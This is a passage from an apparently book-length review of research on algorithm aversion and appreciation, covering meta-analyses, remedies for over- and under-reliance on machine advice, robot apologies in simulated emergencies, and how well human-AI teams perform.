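It isn't clear how often fear of blame changes what people do. The practitioners in the study by Kotzian and colleagues thought their superiors were more sceptical of algorithms, but this didn't affect their use of algorithmic forecasts, perhaps because no real superior would see what they had done. Fear of blame can also push people towards algorithms, and Kotzian and colleagues cite evidence that some people use them to delegate unpleasant decisions.

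People may also be unable to tell reliably that an algorithm is better. In the first of the 2015 experiments, 29 of the 90 people who saw both forecasters did not see the model win. The model was better, but its advantage was small compared with the effect of luck over 15 predictions. If all the variation between participants was due to luck, they would have needed about 120 practice predictions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the model come out ahead. Someone who beat the model in practice was not foolish to bet on herself, although she should have given some weight to the model's use of hundreds of students' records.

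This defence doesn't cover the people who saw the model win and still became less willing to use it, or the students in Germany, who knew the exact odds. By choosing the experts, the students gave up an average of 40 cents each. Filiz and colleagues reserve the term "algorithm aversion" for cases like this, in which people knowingly accept a worse expected result.

Some of those students may have thought it worth giving up 40 cents to say that a machine shouldn't judge a criminal case. Sunstein and Gaffe list moral and emotional qualms among the causes of aversion, and a person who has them isn't necessarily confused about the odds. She may care about who makes the decision as well as how often it is right. But she should recognise that in a real court, rejecting a more accurate algorithm would mean more wrong decisions about defendants. The case for calling aversion irrational is strongest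 when someone wants only accuracy, has no extra information and knows that the algorithm is better.

### Replications and failures to replicate

*Replication report resources*, a set of course notes, describes a 2021 study by Jung and Seiter as the only published replication of the 2015 paper. The study repeated the airline task and found an effect of similar size. Without practice, 67 percent of people chose the algorithm, compared with 47 percent of those who had seen both forecasters. Both figures are higher than in the original, so people had become more willing to use the algorithm, but seeing it err still made them less likely to choose it.

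Leffrang and colleagues did not find that bad advice reduced people's use of an algorithm more than their use of a human expert. They asked people in the UK to forecast river levels and decide how high to stack sandbags, with identical advice attributed to either an algorithm or an expert. The advice was badly wrong in the first of ten rounds, when following it cost participants 30 percent of their starting money, but it was good after that. People's use of the algorithm then grew faster than their use of the expert. Averaged over the experiment, the weight of advice (how far people moved their forecasts toward the advice) was 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert.

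The experiment had only 87 participants in its final analysis, so it could have missed a small effect. Unlike the 2015 participants, they saw the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have helped them recognise the first mistake as unusual.

Kotzian and colleagues argue that the standard experiment exaggerates algorithm aversion because it asks people to give up a forecast they have worked on, which they may be reluctant to do whether the alternative comes from a human or an algorithm. In their experiments, practitioners received two forecasts from other sources and used them to make their own. One came from a human, and the other came from either a human or an algorithm. They found very little aversion with this design.

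Attachment to one's own work can't account for all of the 2015 results, though. People who chose between the model and a stranger had no forecast of their own to defend, yet those who had seen both forecasters were still up to 24 points less likely to choose the model. The drop was up to 41 points when people chose between the model and their own forecast. If the two experiments are comparable, attachment might explain a good part of that difference.

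Kotzian and colleagues also found that participants noticed when one human forecaster was better than another, but an algorithm's lead had to be much larger before they saw it as better. Managers who install an accurate algorithm therefore can't assume that their staff will notice its accuracy.

In most of these experiments, people see the right answer soon after the forecast, so they easily notice an algorithm's errors. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medieval treaty may never learn that the answer was wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see, so their findings are compatible with the heavy reliance on wrong AI answers in the film experiments.

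Language models increasingly have to choose between sources, and leaving the choice to them may not remove bias. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that language models are also biased in how they treat algorithms and human experts, and that their biases are inconsistent. A company that asks a language model to pick the better of two forecasts would still need to check its choices against the forecasters' records.

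## When people prefer the machine's advice, and why studies disagree

Most experiments on algorithm aversion ask people to choose between an algorithm and a human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) instead gave people identical advice, told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, and measured how far each group moved towards it. People gave the advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it, a result the researchers called *algorithm appreciation*.

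### The same advice with two labels

In the first experiment, participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The true weight was 164 pounds. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the advice either to people or to an algorithm. The table shows the average weight of advice under each label in this experiment and three later ones.

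| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, algorithm | Weight of advice, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whether one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing a weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers who study judgement to predict the results of the matchmaking task. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight than an algorithm's advice, but participants gave it 0.11 less.

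Preferring the algorithm isn't necessarily a bias, because people can infer something from the label about where the number came from. In the song task, one group learned that the forecast combined the guesses of 275 other participants, while the other group learned only that "an algorithm" had made it. The second group might reasonably have imagined a program with access to sales data.

Algorithm appreciation does not mean that people trust algorithms too much. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one person and the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5 for the person's advice and 314/315, or almost 1, for the algorithm's. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short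 of the best weight for it.

Experts showed less preference for an algorithm's advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security, most of whom made forecasts at work. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and estimated the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. The online participants relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people, while the professionals relied little on either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. Three events are too few to rank the two groups as forecasters, but the result suggests that experts' apparent aversion to algorithms may partly be a reluctance to take anyone's advice.

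### How much the results vary

Other experiments found that people prefer humans, and researchers have since combined the results. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, pools 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans, with a Cohen's *d* of −0.21. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual responses. At this value, a randomly chosen person who had judged a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person who had judged an AI about 56 percent of the time.

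Effects vary widely around this average. The results tables for the meta-analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*, give a range of −1.20 to 0.78 for the true effect in a new study of this kind. If effects are normally distributed with that spread, people would favour the machine in about a third of such studies, so a sound experiment could find either pattern.

Aversion also seems to be fading. The average was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on, when people rated the competence and performance of AI about as highly as those of humans. The newest articles in the tables date from 2023, so most of this change came before chatbots were widely used.

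*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, covers 442 results from 163 studies and separates them by context. People favoured AI (*d* = 0.27) where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. They favoured humans in all other contexts (*d* = −0.50), so thinking AI more capable was not enough when people wanted someone to consider their own circumstances.

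### Whether people have seen the machine fail

The two best-known papers on the subject conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people turned away from a model after seeing it err, whereas Logg and colleagues gave no feedback on anyone's accuracy. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from Dietvorst's 2015 paper, 66 percent of people chose the algorithm over their own estimate before seeing any results. In their replication, Jung and Seiter found nearly the same share among people who had not yet seen the algorithm err.

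People don't always reject a machine's advice after seeing it make an error. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer a computer's arguments after seeing it make mistakes. In the sandbag experiment, people came back to the algorithm after a bad first round.

People also respond to what researchers tell them about accuracy. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the average effect is −0.53 when the AI performs worse than the human, −0.23 when they perform equally well and −0.11 when the AI performs better. The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a machine may have to be better than a person to be equally welcome. But the tables classify only 165 of the 440 results this way. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, complain that some studies describe the human more fully than the algorithm, and cite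 a 2020 literature review by Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl on the difficulty this creates. If participants know that the human is a doctor with 20 years' experience but nothing about the algorithm, their choice doesn't show what they think of algorithms in general.

### Who the machine is competing with

People are more willing to choose an algorithm over a stranger than over themselves. In the airline task, 88 percent of participants chose the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66 percent did when the alternative was their own. The two groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but participants were more confident in themselves than in the stranger. Some of what researchers have called algorithm aversion is therefore probably overconfidence.

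Whether the human is an expert matters just as much. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the average effect is −0.27 when people compare AI with an expert and 0.01 when they compare it with a non-expert. Because 81 percent of the results involve an expert, the overall figure of −0.21 mostly measures how people feel about replacing experts. Logg and colleagues used other participants as the human advisers, which helps explain why they found algorithm appreciation. They also point out that there is no clear standard for how much weight a single expert deserves, so it is hard to say when preferring the expert is a mistake.

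### Tasks that seem to need a human

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, argue that people trust algorithms more with objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which seem to depend on intuition or opinion. They ran online advertisements for dating and financial advice. For dating advice, 2.1 percent of people clicked when the adviser was human and 0.5 percent when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8 and 1.6 percent. A click shows interest rather than reliance, but these people didn't know they were in an experiment.

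How people see a task can change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes another test in which more people clicked on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it described objective, quantifiable data as the best way to choose whom to date. Castelo and colleagues also asked people to forecast a stock index. Those told that feelings drive share prices relied less on an algorithm than those who had read that prices depend on numerical indicators. The difference disappeared when participants had first read about algorithms that create art and recognise emotions.

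The meta-analyses give this explanation little support. The average effect in *Descriptive Statistics* is −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The supplement to Qin and colleagues' *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports that 13 people rated 93 situations for how much logic and emotion they involved. Neither rating helped predict where people would prefer AI, whether the researchers combined the two or paired each with one of their own measures.

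The need for personal treatment is a better predictor of whether people will accept a machine's advice. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use a medical service, and would pay less for it, when a computer provided it. The paper attributes this to *uniqueness neglect*, a worry that the machine will overlook what is distinctive about a patient. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or when the patient was someone else.

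Logg and colleagues may have found algorithm appreciation even in matchmaking because their participants were judging on someone else's behalf. They predicted whether a stranger called Julia or Mike would like someone, whereas people who clicked on a dating advertisement were presumably thinking about their own love lives. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* attributes to Castelo and colleagues the similar suggestion that people feel more distant from decisions they make for others.

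Critics reanalysed the medical data and found that people preferred a human to an AI only when the two had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it was better. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They described resistance as one consideration that people weigh alongside others, such as cost and performance. For example, a patient who dislikes automation as much as losing three percentage points of accuracy will choose the doctor if both are right 90 percent of the time, but the machine if its accuracy rises to 95 percent.

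### Whether the machine advises or decides

People mind a machine less if they make the final decision. The average effect in *Descriptive Statistics* is −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy and −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy. Longoni and colleagues similarly found no resistance when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. Logg and colleagues measured the weight of advice only in settings where people could ignore the algorithm, so they tested machines in the role that people find easiest to accept.

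But people may dislike giving up control to anyone. In one of three experiments by Schaap and colleagues, 211 people in the UK imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between an algorithm and a human expert. The researchers varied whether each would only give advice or would invest the money without asking, and whether it would earn 3 or 21 percent. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, not significantly different from the neutral midpoint of 4. Across the three experiments, as in the team's earlier study, control and benefits both affected people's choices, and there was little sign of a general aversion to algorithms.

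*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* describes a 2026 experiment on how these preferences change as AI takes on more of a task. The researchers gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and used the answers to work out which side of eight everyday dilemmas each person should favour, and why. One dilemma was whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Participants then saw replies from three AI advisers. One gave the person's expected conclusion and reasons, another reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and the third started from the person's values but reached the opposite conclusion.

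When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants picked the adviser that shared their values but not their conclusion 40 percent of the time, about 10 points more often than the one that shared only their conclusion. They seem to have cared more about shared values than agreement. When they considered new tasks, they shifted towards the adviser that shared both. They also rejected all three advisers more often, in 38 percent of choices when the adviser would act for them, compared with 12 percent when they would only consult it. The study didn't offer a human adviser, so we can't tell how many of those who refused would have let a person act for them.

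### What people say and what they do

People may avoid machines less than their stated opinions suggest. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 results on how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers tended to think less of the machines than of human staff, but they were about as likely to choose the machines and buy from them.

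The other meta-analyses don't clearly confirm this. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the average is −0.14 for studies that measured behaviour and −0.23 for the rest, a difference in the same direction that could be due to chance. *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that appreciation is stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Both patterns could arise if attitudes are more extreme than behaviour.

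### What researchers call the machine

The meta-analyses disagree most about robots. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the average effect is −0.83 for robots and −0.24 for algorithms, but Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms. The −0.83 estimate is based on only 13 results, and robots in experiments often do different jobs from algorithms, such as serving food rather than forecasting. Gelbrich and colleagues found that a factor that makes customers accept one type of machine may have no effect, or the opposite effect, on their acceptance of another. A general claim about how people feel about "AI" may therefore be wrong for any particular machine.

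A label can also affect people whose job is to check the machine. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, describes a preregistered experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts reviewed the same recommended grades for the same student work, but some thought the grades came from an AI and others thought they came from a human. If a grade seemed too harsh, the experts raised it more when they thought an AI had given it. Parker puts the difference at 22 percent, which would mean, for example, adding 6.1 marks to an AI's grade where they would have added 5 to a human's. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the difference was large enough to matter to students, or which set of grades was fairer.

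### Quiz teams that could watch their machines

In most of these experiments, people meet a machine once and have little reason to care how well it does. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside AI systems. Before each round, a team picked two of these systems as teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw both systems' suggestions and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 43 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a randomly chosen AI teammate and 82 percent for the players' final answers.

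The teams rarely misjudged when to rely on the machines. They missed 3.9 percent of the opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one, and they switched to an AI's wrong answer in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had been right. Both errors were far more common in the hotel review experiment. Quiz players can often recognise a right answer once they see it, whereas a genuine review may look just like a fake one. About half the time, the players also had no answer they were confident in, and then they nearly always took an AI's suggestion.

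Both errors were more common when an AI agreed with the team or with the other AI on a wrong answer. When one AI backed the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team missed the right answer 64.5 percent of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own right answers more than 10 percent of the time. Some of this increase may come from the questions, since a question that both a team and an AI get wrong is probably harder than most.

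Going with the majority is usually sensible, because two systems that make mistakes independently will seldom give the same wrong answer to an open question. But many AI systems use the same underlying models and may share their mistakes, so agreement between them can be weaker evidence than it looks. The quiz systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind today's. Better models would leave fewer mistakes for players to catch, but could still share the ones they made.

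The players also treated a machine's advice differently from its decisions. On other questions, an AI could answer without asking its team, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. One AI heard the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence. The right answer was Christ. The team immediately muted it for the rest of the game but could still see its suggestions on the questions they discussed together. Muting helped eight of the nine teams. The players also got better at using advice. When their AI teammates disagreed, they picked the right one 27 percent of the time early in the tournament and 75 percent of the time later.

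### Which pattern to expect

We should expect people to prefer a machine's advice when they want a factual estimate, have not seen the machine fail, can ignore its answer and would otherwise rely on an amateur. A traveller who asks an app how long a drive will take is in this position. We should expect people to prefer the expert when a machine would replace one in a decision about their own lives, particularly if its record is no better than the expert's. Between these extremes, the best-supported predictions are that people will use an algorithm less if they have seen it err or have their own answer to defend, because experimenters varied both factors directly. The evidence about robots and about attitudes is too inconsistent to support a prediction.

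The evacuation experiments partly fit this pattern, since more people went without the robot when they had to choose whether to use it or could follow a crowd instead. The smoky hallway result is harder to explain, because people there followed a robot they had just watched get lost. An error may matter mainly when people are comparing the machine with an alternative. Researchers could test this by adding a human guide who points the other way. If this is right, far more people should abandon the robot, especially those who have seen it get lost.

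## What corrects too much and too little reliance

Designers can usually increase or decrease how much people rely on a machine. Getting people to follow its right advice and reject its wrong advice is much harder, and many remedies that seem to do this only make people follow all of its advice more often or less often.

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with a machine's help, accepting 70 percent of its right advice and 50 percent of its wrong advice. The table compares three made-up remedies by people's scores out of 100, both with an accurate machine and with one that has begun to receive cases it was not built for.

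| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Score if the machine gets 80 right | Score if the machine gets 40 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 70% | 50% | 66 | 58 |
| Raises all reliance | 85% | 65% | 75 | 55 |
| Lowers all reliance | 55% | 35% | 57 | 61 |
| Improves discrimination | 80% | 30% | 78 | 74 |

Getting people to rely on a machine more in every case is worthwhile if the machine is better than they are and stays better. But a researcher who tested this remedy only with an accurate machine might conclude that it had improved people's judgement, when it would leave them worse off with a machine that is worse than they are.

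### Letting people adjust the forecast

People who refuse a better algorithm often accept it if they can change its answers a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict how high school students had done on a maths test. Everyone learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32 percent of people who had to take its forecasts unchanged, and by 76 percent of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

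The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47 percent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The figure was 71 percent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent for up to 5 and 68 percent for up to 2. The effect also holds for forecasts made by people. In a further study, the option to adjust forecasts raised the share of people willing to use another person's from 21 to 41 percent, and a model's from 46 to 69 percent.

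A third experiment tested whether this willingness would survive seeing the model err. The researchers assigned 818 people a method for ten forecasts, told them how far off they had been and let them choose a method for ten more. More than 80 percent in every group still used the model in some way. The average errors in the second round were:

| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
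| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

The difference between the top two rows could easily be due to chance, so small adjustments didn't clearly help, and large ones seem to have hurt. The comparison is imperfect because people chose their own methods in this round. But in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods, people who could adjust freely also did worse than those who had to use the model without adjustments.

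This remedy therefore raises reliance without making people better at spotting the model's mistakes. Greater reliance was enough here because the model was more accurate than the participants and used the same information. A tight limit on adjustments could do harm if users have information the model doesn't use.

### Showing confidence or withholding advice

If a machine reports how confident it is, people have some basis for telling its good advice from its bad. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which includes the law school test experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. In the same paper, people also judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative. The machine was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set, and 7 of its 8 mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident.

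Someone who checked only those 25 reviews could therefore catch nearly all the mistakes with half the work, but would still have to judge each one well. The machine was right on 18 of the 25, so rejecting all its low-confidence advice would lose more right answers than it gained.

Some participants used the confidence figure this way. Of the 90 whose comments mentioned it, 27 percent described a cut-off below which they distrusted the machine. On the beer reviews, people who saw the advice and the confidence figure were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for people alone and 84 percent for the machine. But no group saw the advice without the figure, so we can't tell how much the figure helped. Raees and Papangelis include displays of uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect on appropriate reliance. A confidence figure can help only if it tracks the machine's real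 accuracy, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their machine's scores before they could use them.

A system can also withhold advice in some cases. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that advised either on every decision or only on some. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, apparently because they found it less tiring to weigh the advice against their own views. People who didn't consider themselves experts tended to accept less.

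All the advice was sound, and the researchers withheld it at random, so the experiment couldn't test whether people became better at rejecting wrong advice. A real system would withhold its weakest advice, so people would see less wrong advice and could make fewer errors even if their judgement stayed the same.

### Explanations

Many researchers hoped that explanations would let people see when a machine's reasoning was faulty. In the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that had most influenced the machine's verdict. In the law school test, they gave participants a short written argument for the machine's answer. People who saw either kind of explanation were not clearly more accurate than people who saw only the confidence figure.

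On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the machine's answer made people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations made people rely on the machine more whether it was right or wrong. These participants had good reason to be careful, since they earned bonuses for accuracy and learned after each question whether they had been right. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the machine was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to see.

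The arguments in the law school test were bound to be of little help in telling right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers had written a plausible argument for every answer. An explanation can help someone judge advice only if it looks different when the advice is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the second most likely answer when the machine was unsure. People then agreed with the machine less often on those questions, which helps only if they can find a better answer, and their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

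### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step at the moment of decision that pushes people to think instead of accepting the machine's answer by habit. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals.

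Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The three forcing steps did about equally well, so the table combines them:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
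| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people much better at resisting wrong suggestions but barely changed their overall accuracy. We can infer from the averages that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67 percent with forcing. Forcing therefore made people better at telling right advice from wrong, because it reduced acceptance of right advice by about 5 percentage points and of wrong advice by 16. But right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so the small loss on them cancelled most of the gain.

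Cognitive forcing would be more valuable if following wrong advice did more harm than rejecting right advice. Even with forcing, people who got wrong suggestions did far worse than people with no AI did on the same meals.

People also rated the forcing versions as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the others. They liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. In general, people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses the design users say they prefer may therefore choose one that encourages over-reliance.

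Forcing may also help some people more than others. Among people who enjoy demanding thought, forcing raised the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2 to 11 percent when the AI was wrong. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance.

### Feedback, incentives and training

In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. This raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 percent. Shaw and Nave report that the incentives and feedback improved accuracy more when the AI was right, which suggests that people hadn't just turned against it.

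This is some of the better evidence that a remedy can help people tell right advice from wrong. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback, and people still failed to reject most of the wrong advice. Payment also reduced reliance in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, but nearly all the advice there was wrong, so this doesn't show that people got better at telling the two apart.

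Feedback can also push people from one extreme to the other. One participant in Bansal and colleagues' book review task reported ignoring the machine's advice after getting two answers wrong. A participant in the beer review task got several wrong alone and then followed the machine every time. Both had learned something about who was more accurate overall but, unlike the quiz players described earlier, they had not learned which advice to accept.

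Training has a weaker record than changing the task. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases did. In Skitka's experiments, teaching students about automation bias led them to follow fewer wrong instructions but not to miss fewer events. Laws that rely on training staff to oversee AI may therefore achieve less than their drafters hope unless the work also gives staff a reason and an opportunity to check the AI's output.

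### When a robot apologises

A robot that has made a mistake can try to regain people's trust by talking to them. Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested this in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* with 319 people in a virtual office. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

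Without any message, 71 percent of people followed the robot if it had taken the direct route, compared with 24 percent if it had taken the roundabout one. The researchers then tried several messages after the roundabout route, each in a speech bubble above the robot:

| Message | When it appeared | Clearly raised following? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | Just after the mistake | No |
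| "I promise to be a better guide next time." | Just after the mistake | No |
| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get to the meeting room." | During the emergency | Yes |
| "I promise to be a better guide this time." | During the emergency | Yes |
| "This exit is closer." | During the emergency | Yes |
| An empty speech bubble | During the emergency | No |

After an apology or a promise, people followed the robot about as often as one that had made no mistake, but only if the message appeared when they had to decide whether to follow. The result with the empty bubble suggests that people responded to the words and not just to something new on the screen. Robinette and colleagues suspect that a promise about "next time" has little effect because there may never be a next time.

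The evidence on timing is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the two apologies could have been due to chance, with only 34 people in each group. The researchers excluded people who couldn't recall the robot's message. In a real fire, some people wouldn't take the message in, so its effect would probably be smaller.

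Whether a robot should apologise depends on whether it still has the fault. In the earlier worked example, a guide robot had a 9.5 percent chance of pointing the wrong way, which rose to about 29 percent once it had got lost. If every robot apologises after getting lost, people can't tell from the apology whether theirs is reliable, and someone who follows it because it apologised still has about a 29 percent chance of being pointed the wrong way.

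A robot's message could be worth heeding if the robot could give it only after being repaired or passing a test. Suppose it can promise to do better only after passing a test that 90 percent of reliable robots and 10 percent of unreliable ones pass. If it makes the promise, the chance that it will point the wrong way falls to about 10 percent, almost what it was before the robot got lost, so trusting it again would be reasonable.

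"This exit is closer" is the most troubling of the messages. It gave people a relevant reason to follow the robot, but it wasn't really true. The two exits were about equally far away, and participants didn't check. A designer could use the same sentence to save people who would otherwise ignore a good robot or to get them to follow a bad one, and nothing in the experiment suggests that people could tell the difference. In the staged fire at Georgia Tech, people followed a robot that had got lost, even though it hadn't apologized, so designers of physical guide robots may have more reason to discourage misplaced trust than to restore lost trust.

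### Whether people and machines do better together

If people could reliably tell right advice from wrong, a person with a machine should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Measured in Hedges' *g* (Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples), people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23).

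The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns, with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
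| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling a machine that does it well. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, so poor judgement about when to overrule the AI directly reduced the score.

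The type of task made a significant difference across these experiments, but explanations and confidence figures did not. Human–AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). They outperformed the better partner on average when creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but this figure rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

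Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments shrank this loss to −0.20.

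More capable AI has therefore not made the problem go away. But the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so most of them probably tested models well behind the best ones available in late 2026. As models improve, people can also add less by overruling them. With the 97 percent accurate machine described earlier, even a person who knew exactly when to overrule it would raise accuracy by only two percentage points.

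Conversation may work better than a single piece of advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to a language model. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time, GPT-4o alone 71 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, 39 percent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 points and working with Llama by about 16, so people working with either model were more accurate than people alone or that model alone.

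People improved even on questions that the model couldn't solve alone, so they can't just have copied its answers. They might have broken a problem into parts, or noticed a mistake and asked the model to try again. The people who did best with AI weren't always those who did best alone. People got more from the model if they were better at working out what information it had, but they were no better at solving problems without it.

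Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed the data from Bansal and colleagues, whose participants saw advice but couldn't reply to it. On every question the machine got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Those with advice achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the gain they could have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the machine's. The two sets of experiments used different tasks and machines, so conversation may not account for the whole difference. GPT-4o is also an old model, and people may have less to contribute to a conversation with a much stronger one.

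Another option is to divide the work. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers warn that this is only an association, and few experiments in their 2024 review had divided tasks this way. But dividing the work spares people what they find hardest, which is judging a more accurate machine's answers one by one. A pharmacist could leave the dose calculations to the machine and spend her time asking patients what else they are taking, information the machine may not have.

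## The 2021 research agenda on overtrusted robots, and the law since

The law can require designers to add remedies like these, and it decides who pays when an overtrusted machine hurts somebody. Aroyo and colleagues listed six topics they thought researchers and lawmakers knew too little about: the definition of overtrust, deception, human likeness, the people and organisations around a robot, liability, and education. Lawmakers and courts have since acted on several of them.

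### A list from a half-day workshop

On 4 September 2020, the group held an online workshop at RO-MAN, a leading conference on human–robot interaction. The organisers advertised it on Twitter and through their own contacts, accepted seven contributions and drew 25 participants from fields such as law, philosophy, anthropology and robotics. In the last session, the participants named the issues they thought most important, and the moderators grouped these into topics. The moderators then invited the presenters and some other participants to write up the results, and eleven people did.

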